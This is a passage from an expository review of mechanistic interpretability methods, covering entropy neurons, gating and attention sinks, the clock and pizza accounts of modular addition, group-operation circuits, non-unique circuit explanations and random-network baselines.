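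*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a reply. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper divides an interpretability task into three choices: which questions about the network matter and how much, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation e then has an average error:

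L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. People's purposes determine the three choices. Once they have made them, which admissible explanation has the smallest error is a fact about the network.

Suppose we test descriptions of the negation neuron by asking which way it pushes for each of the four phrases, weighting the questions equally and counting a wrong answer as an error of 1. The full description has an average error of 0. A rival description, "pushes towards unfavourable words after any negation", is wrong about "not bad", so its average error is ¼. Once the questions are fixed, these numbers don't depend on anyone's purposes, but someone who cares only about negated praise could drop "not bad" from the list.

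The paper concedes that people can choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, and asks them to report the choice so that readers can see it. It also shows that researchers who make a label pass by dropping questions have to accept that other labels may pass too. If some candidate answers every question correctly, dropping questions can never reduce the number of candidates tied for first place. For example, without "not bad", the rival also has an error of 0, so the evidence no longer favours the full description.

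This answers the objection for anyone who states the purpose and keeps to it. A harder problem is that readers reuse explanations for purposes nobody tested them for. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. Their method was rough, since they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". An editor might justifiably use "gates", a similar verb, after one successful edit, but an auditor who later found it in a catalogue could easily take it to mean that the neuron controls every negation in the model.

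## Do normalisation and gating labels predict anything new about a neuron?

If a catalogue labels a neuron "normalises" or "gates", a reader should be able to predict something about the neuron that the labeller hadn't already observed. The most thorough test of this involves entropy neurons, the kind in the notebook entry, which flatten a language model's probabilities. They are named after entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words.

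### Large vectors that barely move the scores

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named a type of neuron in GPT-2's last MLP layer that has an unusually large output vector but hardly changes any word's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so a large vector that had no effect should have shrunk. The paper proposed that these neurons work through the final LayerNorm. Raising one neuron's activation sharply increased LayerNorm's divisor and raised the entropy of the model's prediction, while the ranking of the words stayed largely the same. For example, doubling the divisor turns scores of 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the top word's probability from 0.87 to 0.67.

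Stolfo and colleagues worked out how such a large vector can have so little direct effect. They ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response drops to almost nothing for about the last dozen directions, starting around the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, so they lengthen the residual stream without favouring particular words.

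Writing into an ignored direction can also raise the scores. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 4 in the directions that the unembedding uses and 3 in an ignored direction, for a total length of 5. A neuron that adds another 3 in the ignored direction raises the total to about 7.2 and lowers the scores by 31%. A neuron that subtracts 3 reduces the total to 4 and raises the scores by 25%. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found a neuron of the second kind, which made the model more confident, and called it an anti-entropy neuron. A reader of the label has to know what is already in the stream to predict even whether the neuron raises or lowers the scores.

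### Holding the divisor fixed

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should lose most of their effect when LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's error changed, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held at its original value. If, for example, the error changes by 0.010 on average in the first case and by 0.002 in the second, 80% of the neuron's effect depends on the divisor.

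In a test on 25,600 tokens of text, fixing the normalisation divisor greatly reduced the effects of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference to those of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that depended on the divisor was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

The result follows partly from the choice of neurons. A neuron in the last layer can affect the output only by changing the scores directly or by changing the divisor, and Stolfo and colleagues had looked for neurons with little direct effect. Still, these neurons could have had no effect on the output. Nor was it guaranteed that a large share of their effect would go through the divisor, since "normalises" describes less than half of what the neurons do in Pythia and Gemma.

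### Removing LayerNorm

A more demanding prediction is that entropy neurons should become useless in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, the average spread over many tokens, so the layer still scaled its input but by the same amount for every token. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. On filtered test text, the finished models' error was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model.

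The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium stood out as entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Their output vectors stayed large and still pointed mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy of the output by more than 3% and changed the error by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, ablating them had no measurable effect on either.

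Baroni and colleagues also gave a copy of GPT-2 Medium the same amount of extra training without removing LayerNorm. Its entropy neurons became weaker but still worked, so the extra training explains part of the lost effect and the removal of LayerNorm explains the rest. Someone identifying entropy neurons from their weights alone would give these three neurons the same label in every version of the model, although they do nothing in the version without LayerNorm.

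The label does not explain all of the experiment's results. Baroni and colleagues concluded that idle entropy neurons were not the only cause of overconfidence in the models without LayerNorm. When they ablated the top three entropy neurons in the extra-trained copy of GPT-2 Small, which still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its error still differed by about 0.06. They also report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model, moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

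### When entropy neurons fire

We can't tell from the label "normalises" which texts activate a neuron. Stolfo and colleagues found part of the answer by giving GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repeat, induction heads find the earlier copy and the model becomes very confident about what comes next. The activation of several entropy neurons also changed. When the researchers held one of these, neuron 2378, at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. In ordinary text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

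They traced the neuron's activation to an induction head in an earlier layer. Making this head attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average output during repeats, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to the particular words. Adding the same average output during the first pass had little effect, so some other component is probably also needed.

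The six entropy neurons differed in ways that no one could have predicted from that label alone. One fired strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat, when continued repetition is least certain. For two others, undoing their change in activation slightly raised the entropy, so the change had made the model more confident.

Stolfo and colleagues think that neuron 2378 lowers the model's confidence that a repetition will continue, which limits the error if it breaks off. To see when this would help, suppose the word that continues a repetition has a score of 6 and its only rival has a score of 0. Halving the scores lowers the first word's probability from 99.8% to 95.3%. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, so halving the scores raises the error by 0.046 when the repetition continues and lowers it by 2.95 when it breaks off. The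 neuron therefore reduces the average error if repetitions break off more than about 1.5% of the time. As this implies, ablating the neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly lowered the error where the model was right and sharply raised it where the model was confidently wrong.

Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, might also make entropy neurons more common. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout. Both unembeddings responded weakly to some directions, and the response was even weaker in the version trained with dropout. The comparison covered only the unembedding, so it doesn't show whether dropout changes the number of entropy neurons.

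### A prediction that partly failed

If an entropy neuron only rescales the scores, removing it should never change the model's top choice. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that it sometimes does. They gave models a false statement and then the start of the same sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from what it learned in training, or produce something else.

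Ablating the entropy neurons made copying slightly more common. When Phi-1.5's original answer had matched neither the prompt nor its training, the ablated model copied the prompt 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. When the original answer had come from training, the model switched to the prompt's answer only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The main figures for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B ranged from 2% to 6.2%. These effects are small, so it would be misleading to replace "normalises" with "suppresses copying".

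Changed answers are still evidence that the neurons do something besides rescaling, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring word, and scaling all the scores equally doesn't change which word that is. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, so any changed answers there must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the scores. In models with LayerNorm, a learned constant that the layer adds after the division could also change the order of the scores. The entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B were also unusual in having smaller output vectors than other neurons.

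The label has also been of limited use in explaining how confident models are. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, often changes the model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't explain the change. It compared only weights, so the neurons might still fire differently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that research on these neurons concerns the calibration of a model's output probabilities, which leaves open how a model computes the confidence it expresses in words.

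### What controls what in a gated neuron

Every SwiGLU neuron gates by design, so a useful label must also specify which signal controls which. Gerstner and Schütze get part of this from the weights by measuring the cosine between a neuron's output vector w and each of its two reading vectors, the gate vector g and a second vector u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. They count a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as alignment. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so this much alignment is unlikely to be an accident.

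The cosines sort neurons into six classes. For g, only the strength of the alignment matters, because the sign of w is partly a convention.

| Class | Output vector w | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Along u, and aligned with g | Strengthens the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite to u, and aligned with g | Weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Along u only | Strengthens u's direction if the gate is open |
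| Conditional depletion | Opposite to u only | Weakens u's direction if the gate is open |
| Proportional change | Aligned with g only | Adds to or subtracts from g's direction, depending on u |
| Orthogonal output | Aligned with neither | Writes something different from what it reads |

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last few layers of all 12 models, neurons tend more often to weaken what they read. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier layers add information related to what the text mentions, and that the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

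A neuron's class lets us predict its behaviour, which the label "gates" does not. When a conditional enrichment neuron's gate is open, reversing the signal along u should reverse what the neuron writes, and ablating the neuron should weaken u's direction in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations, so their suggestion about what the layers do is still a hypothesis.

The case studies show how a neuron's class can mislead. One neuron in OLMo-7B belongs to the depletion class and should weaken the direction for the word "again". In some contexts where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once", the gate input is slightly below zero. SiLU then gives a small negative number, so the neuron strengthens "again". A reader could predict this from the neuron's full formula but would predict the opposite from its class alone.

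The two signals can also be nearly the same. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use both to detect one concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. If g and u were both (1, 0), the gate would be open and the activation positive for half of all inputs. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both conditions hold for only a quarter, so the neuron detects the concept more precisely. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B uses both vectors to detect whether the next word is likely to be "well", and fires strongly after "Oh". From its class alone, a reader would probably expect one concept to control another.

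A class also leaves out which words or ideas a neuron involves. A neuron that strengthens "well" and one that strengthens "review" can belong to the same class, and only their content shows when each matters.

### Attention sinks as learned gates

Attention heads in most transformers have no built-in gate, so finding that training had produced one would be informative. The candidate is the attention sink, a pattern in which many heads direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

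An attention head divides its attention among the tokens with a softmax, so its attention weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. If the head reads almost nothing from the first token, it can put attention there and add almost nothing to its output. If it puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the rest, its output is about a tenth of what it would have been with all its attention on the rest, as if a gate had let only a tenth through. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this correspondence and notes that each head gets its own gate this way.

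*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes Miller's earlier proposal to add 1 to the softmax's divisor so that attention heads can output nothing. If a text has two tokens and both score −3, an ordinary softmax gives each half the attention. With the extra 1, each gets less than 5%, so the head can output almost nothing without an attention sink.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built gates into the attention layers and trained the models from scratch. Their most effective gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's residual stream. If sinks are makeshift gates, heads with a real gate should rely on them much less. With this gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

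Adding a gate changes a network in several ways, so the comparison with other gates is the most informative part of the experiment.

| Gate in Qiu and colleagues' models | Average gate value | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, many values per head | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| Separate for each head, one value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Applied to what heads read from each token | 0.22 | 29.7% |
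| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row is also separate for each head and depends on the current token, but it can't close. It made the model somewhat better at predicting text and left the sinks almost untouched, so the extra parameters and multiplication can't be what removed the sinks in other rows. Sinks largely disappeared only when a gate could silence one head on one token, which a sink also lets a head do.

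Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter models, also trained from scratch. Gates that depended on the current state of the residual stream eliminated sinks if each head had its own gate, but gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks.

Sun and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that sinks are a by-product of normalisation. In many models, the first token's vector contains a few enormous entries, and normalisation turns such vectors into nearly the same vector every time, which makes them easy for attention to target. They added a second normalisation step at the end of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced normalisation with a function that treats each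 entry separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and sinks became more common, at 61.0%.

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm fit this result. Their first token's vector lost most of its unusual length, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Removing LayerNorm therefore disabled the entropy neurons but left most sinks in place, as one would expect if the neurons depend on normalisation and the sinks mainly serve as gates.

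The label "gate" doesn't predict which heads should output little or nothing on which texts. Sun and colleagues think that sinks steer some heads towards nearby words, which is a partial answer. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) calls the existing explanation of why gates remove sinks "largely phenomenological", because it doesn't show how a gate suppresses the sink in particular rather than shrinking the whole output. The paper proposes that a sink creates one dominant pattern of variation across the tokens' vectors and that the gate shrinks this pattern. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* also cites a result that some tasks require sinks.

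### Supplying or removing an operation

The LayerNorm and attention experiments are two versions of the same test. If researchers think a learned component performs an operation, they can either remove the built-in part it relies on or build the operation into the model. In both cases, the learned component should become idle.

Removing LayerNorm from a finished model tests how entropy neurons work, and the neurons remained but had no effect. Adding a gate before training tests why sinks exist, because training can then produce a model without them. A large change to a network can stop a component from having an effect for many reasons, so both tests need controls, such as the GPT-2 that got extra training but kept LayerNorm, and the gate that can't close.

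An experiment on image classifiers shows why the supplied operation needs an exact description. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, as in the brain, to recognise items of clothing in images of varying brightness. When the networks had built-in layer normalisation, removing the inhibitory units made no significant difference to accuracy. One would expect this result if inhibition normalises, but also if the inhibitory units were useless for the task.

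Eyono and colleagues then removed the built-in normalisation and trained the inhibitory units to normalise activity instead. The units did so, but the network still performed worse than one with built-in normalisation. Built-in normalisation also changes the error signals that training sends backwards through the network, and adding that change eliminated the difference in performance. Most of the benefit came from subtracting the average error and very little from rescaling. "Normalises" therefore correctly described what the inhibitory units did to activity, but it didn't predict whether they would help the network learn.

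The test can also fail because a network hasn't learned to use the operation that researchers supply. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) added similar gates to small models and trained them for only 1,500 steps. Average attention on sinks fell from 0.316 to 0.261, but models without gates ranged from 0.089 to 0.455, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. The gates were open most of the time, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' much longer training. A sink that persists next to an open gate is weak evidence against the idea that sinks are gates, so researchers who run this test should report how much the network uses the supplied operation.

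Researchers could also run the supply version on entropy neurons by giving a model one extra output that divides all the word scores by a number computed from the current token, then training it from scratch. If entropy neurons exist to regulate confidence, training should produce fewer or weaker ones, provided the model learns to use the new output. If they appeared in the usual numbers and still affected the model's output, the label "normalises" would leave out something important about why models have them.

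## Can evidence show which operation a component performs?

A label can correctly predict a component's behaviour and still name the wrong operation, because a different operation may produce the same behaviour. One of the longest-running debates about this is over very small networks that do modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers can run these networks on every possible input and read every weight, so if evidence can identify a single operation in any network, it should in these.

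### Adding angles or averaging points

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and concluded that it adds angles. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers, so to add two angles it has to multiply:

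cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

For 10 and 3, this is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, the cosine of 30°. A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its two neighbours and −1 for the number opposite it.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, which place consecutive numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, and adds up the scores. If the circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

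Nanda and colleagues found that the network's weights and activations repeat at these five frequencies. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described an algorithm that uses the same circles without multiplying the inputs. They called it the pizza algorithm and the addition of angles the clock algorithm. Like the networks Yip and colleagues studied, a pizza network averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, so the network only needs to identify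 which line the midpoint is on.

The weak point is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the correct answers are 2 and 0. The two algorithms therefore produce different scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Under the clock formula, the correct answer always scores 1. Under the pizza formula, it scores 0.71 for 5 + 8, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 10 + 4.

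Much of Nanda and colleagues' evidence doesn't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. A pizza network would also have weights that repeat at a few frequencies, and it would also fail if those frequencies were removed. Zhong and colleagues therefore used tests on which the two algorithms give different results. They applied these tests to two networks that add modulo 59, one with fixed, equal attention to both inputs and one that learns its attention.

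| Test | Expected of a clock | Expected of a pizza | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of slightly changing each input | Low | Near 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Share of the spread in correct scores that remains among pairs the same distance apart | High | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | High | Errors on near-opposite pairs | 91.4% | 100% |

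The first test works because an average treats both inputs alike, whereas in a product the effect of changing one input depends on the other. All three tests classify the network with fixed attention as running the pizza algorithm and the one with learned attention as running the clock algorithm. Other networks seemed to run both algorithms at once or to run more complicated ones.

A formula that fits a network's scores well may still not be the one the network computes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from the clock and pizza formulas and found that each formula's terms accounted for 81% of the variance in the other's scores. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily have taken such a figure as confirmation. Adding the pizza terms to the clock terms and measuring how much the fit improved was more informative. The fit improved by 19 percentage points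 for artificial pizza scores but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks, about as much as for random noise.

### Does a more abstract name settle the dispute?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza networks both implement versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem can be used to find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from remainders alone. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which narrows the answer to 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

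Mathematicians call these evenly spaced lists cosets. A prime number such as 59 has no useful cosets. But a neuron can respond to an approximate coset, which is a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so sets from several circles overlap mainly at the correct answer.

This abstract description implies that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to a theorem in the paper, 14 randomly chosen circles at modulus 59, or 25 at modulus 5,900, are enough to give a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at most half as much as the correct one. The number of circles in clock, pizza and plain MLP networks did grow roughly logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, networks also tended to learn circles that produce them.

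The abstract name is informative, but by design it leaves out the difference that Zhong and colleagues were testing for. The paper compares its algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Networks that share the abstract algorithm may differ in which sums they nearly get wrong, just as programs that share the search method may differ in speed. The abstract description is therefore enough to explain how the networks are alike, but not to find the sums that each one nearly gets wrong.

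A description can also be too abstract to explain a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing two interpretations is meaningful only at a fixed level of abstraction. If any level is allowed, two networks have "the same interpretation" whenever they compute the same input-output function. "Adds modulo 59" would then be a correct interpretation of every network in the dispute, though it doesn't explain how any of them does the addition.

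Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network hardly differ even at the lower level. They modelled a first-layer neuron's input as one wave for each number, with offsets φ that training determines. If both waves have the same offset, then:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 × cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

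The right-hand side contains the pizza's fading factor and the direction of the midpoint, so such neurons receive only the average of the two points. Across hundreds of trained networks, the offsets were nearly equal with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the inputs in Zhong and colleagues' published clock network formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the ring a clock should produce. Their method could detect a difference where there was one, since MLPs that received the two numbers side by side kept both angles separate. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

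This conflicts with Zhong and colleagues' tests less than it seems to, because the two groups looked at different stages of the computation. The test of distance uses the final scores. Yip and colleagues found that networks that average their inputs can also have a weaker signal that compensates when the main one fades. Such a network can produce fairly steady scores without multiplying anything, so steady scores are poor evidence of a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 on the test of distance, which clearly classify its networks as clocks, but these values also describe only the scores.

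The effects of small input changes still differed greatly between the two published networks, with similarity scores of 99% and 33%. The networks must therefore differ somewhere, perhaps in how attention combines the numbers, even if their first neurons receive similar signals. Calling a network a "clock" or a "pizza" had implied two claims, one about how it combines its inputs and one about its scores, and the evidence supports these claims to different degrees.

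### Two partial accounts of the same neurons

A similar dispute arose over networks that multiply the elements of a group, a set of operations that you can combine and undo. One example is the set of 120 possible shuffles of five cards, where performing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the one that results from combining them.

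*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks using representation theory, which studies ways of assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices of the two shuffles. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the diagonal entries. With the simplest matrices for shuffles, the total is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other. The clock algorithm is a special case, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

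Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and gave a different account. In the example, a neuron detects whether a particular card ends up in a particular slot, which happens in 24 of the 120 shuffles. One part of its input depends only on where the first shuffle moves the card, and the other depends only on which position the second shuffle fills the slot from. If the positions match, the two parts cancel and the neuron does not fire. Otherwise it can fire, which favours the 96 shuffles that put the card elsewhere.

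Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested these explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that find the largest number. They trained 100 networks on the 120 shuffles. The minimum accuracy they proved from the coset account was 0% for every network. They couldn't prove a useful minimum from the representation account either, because it left the neurons' non-linear step unexplained.

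Both accounts were nonetheless true of the neurons in all the networks they examined. Each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and was roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. But the coset account didn't determine a neuron's inputs when the positions differed, and neither account explained how the neurons fit together.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation supplies this. In the card example, the network gives a value, say 1 to 5, to each of the five positions a card can hold between the two shuffles, and it has a neuron for every pairing of a card with a final slot. Each neuron takes the value of the position from which the second shuffle fills the slot and subtracts the value of the position where the first shuffle put the card. If the result is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that puts that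 card in that slot, relative to the other answers.

The correct answer never loses points, because its positions match and all its differences are 0. Suppose a wrong answer swaps the cards at positions 2 and 5. The differences for those two cards are 3 and −3, so one neuron fires and the answer loses 3 points. In any wrong answer, the five differences add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive. This argument requires all 25 neurons to use the same five values. If each neuron had its own values, the differences for both swapped cards could be negative, and the wrong answer would tie with the correct one.

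| Explanation used | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The test therefore also identified networks that Wu and colleagues did not yet understand. When they inspected these failures, they found many networks in which the values differed between neurons or some of the pairings were missing. In the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

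The representation account had left open why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the shuffles much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues' account also explains this difference, because a complete circuit of the kind they describe needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

Stander and colleagues intervened on their networks and got results that fitted the coset account, so the interventions did not expose its gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results still favoured it. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee is also inconclusive, because translating the explanation into a proof may have weakened the guarantee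 more than necessary. The coset account was incomplete, but its 0% guarantee does not measure how much of it was true.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In both disputes, researchers compared two or three explanations that someone had already proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead took a tiny network and tried to list every explanation of it that meets the field's usual criteria. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

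They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. Then they tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.2 count as "true", and AND if only those above 0.6 do. The circuits allowed an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

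They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had placements with perfect scores, 159 in total.

| | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of gate readings | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of placements of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

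Among networks of different sizes trained on single logic gates, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one gate reading.

These counts overstate the disagreement in some ways. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two explanations, and a task with only four basic inputs gives competing explanations few chances to differ. When they trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop after four gates. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can pass if researchers may translate activations into variables however they like.

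Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found differently built but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a kind of demonstration that Cammarata had used, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not that the model needs those particular neurons.

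Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each two-step question tested in three small models. The neurons and questions were different from Cammarata's. Copying in the neurons' activations from the first step of the question (whose answer is "Simba" in the Lion King case) made the model prefer that intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

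In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions. However, giving the 12 neurons their activations from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from them, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any city, so labeling them "capital city neurons" would have been misleading.

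### Testing against a network that has learned nothing

A more basic check is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the operation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs of whether each review was favourable. A simple correlation analysis found apparent signals in many layers, and a trained probe predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance.

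A standard correction for running many tests would remove the false correlations. Results that beat chance but would not beat those from a network with random weights are harder to deal with. Suppose a probe on a trained model is right 70% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the same probe scores 68% on a copy of the model with random weights, training accounts for only 2 of the 20 points above chance.

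*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then had a language model describe the directions. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of directions from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

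Those descriptions of the random copies may have been accurate. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so "fires on the word river" can correctly describe one of its directions. But such a description isn't evidence that training produced anything. Heap and colleagues found that trained models and random copies differ in how widely a direction's activation spreads over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random copies most directions still responded to only one or a few words.

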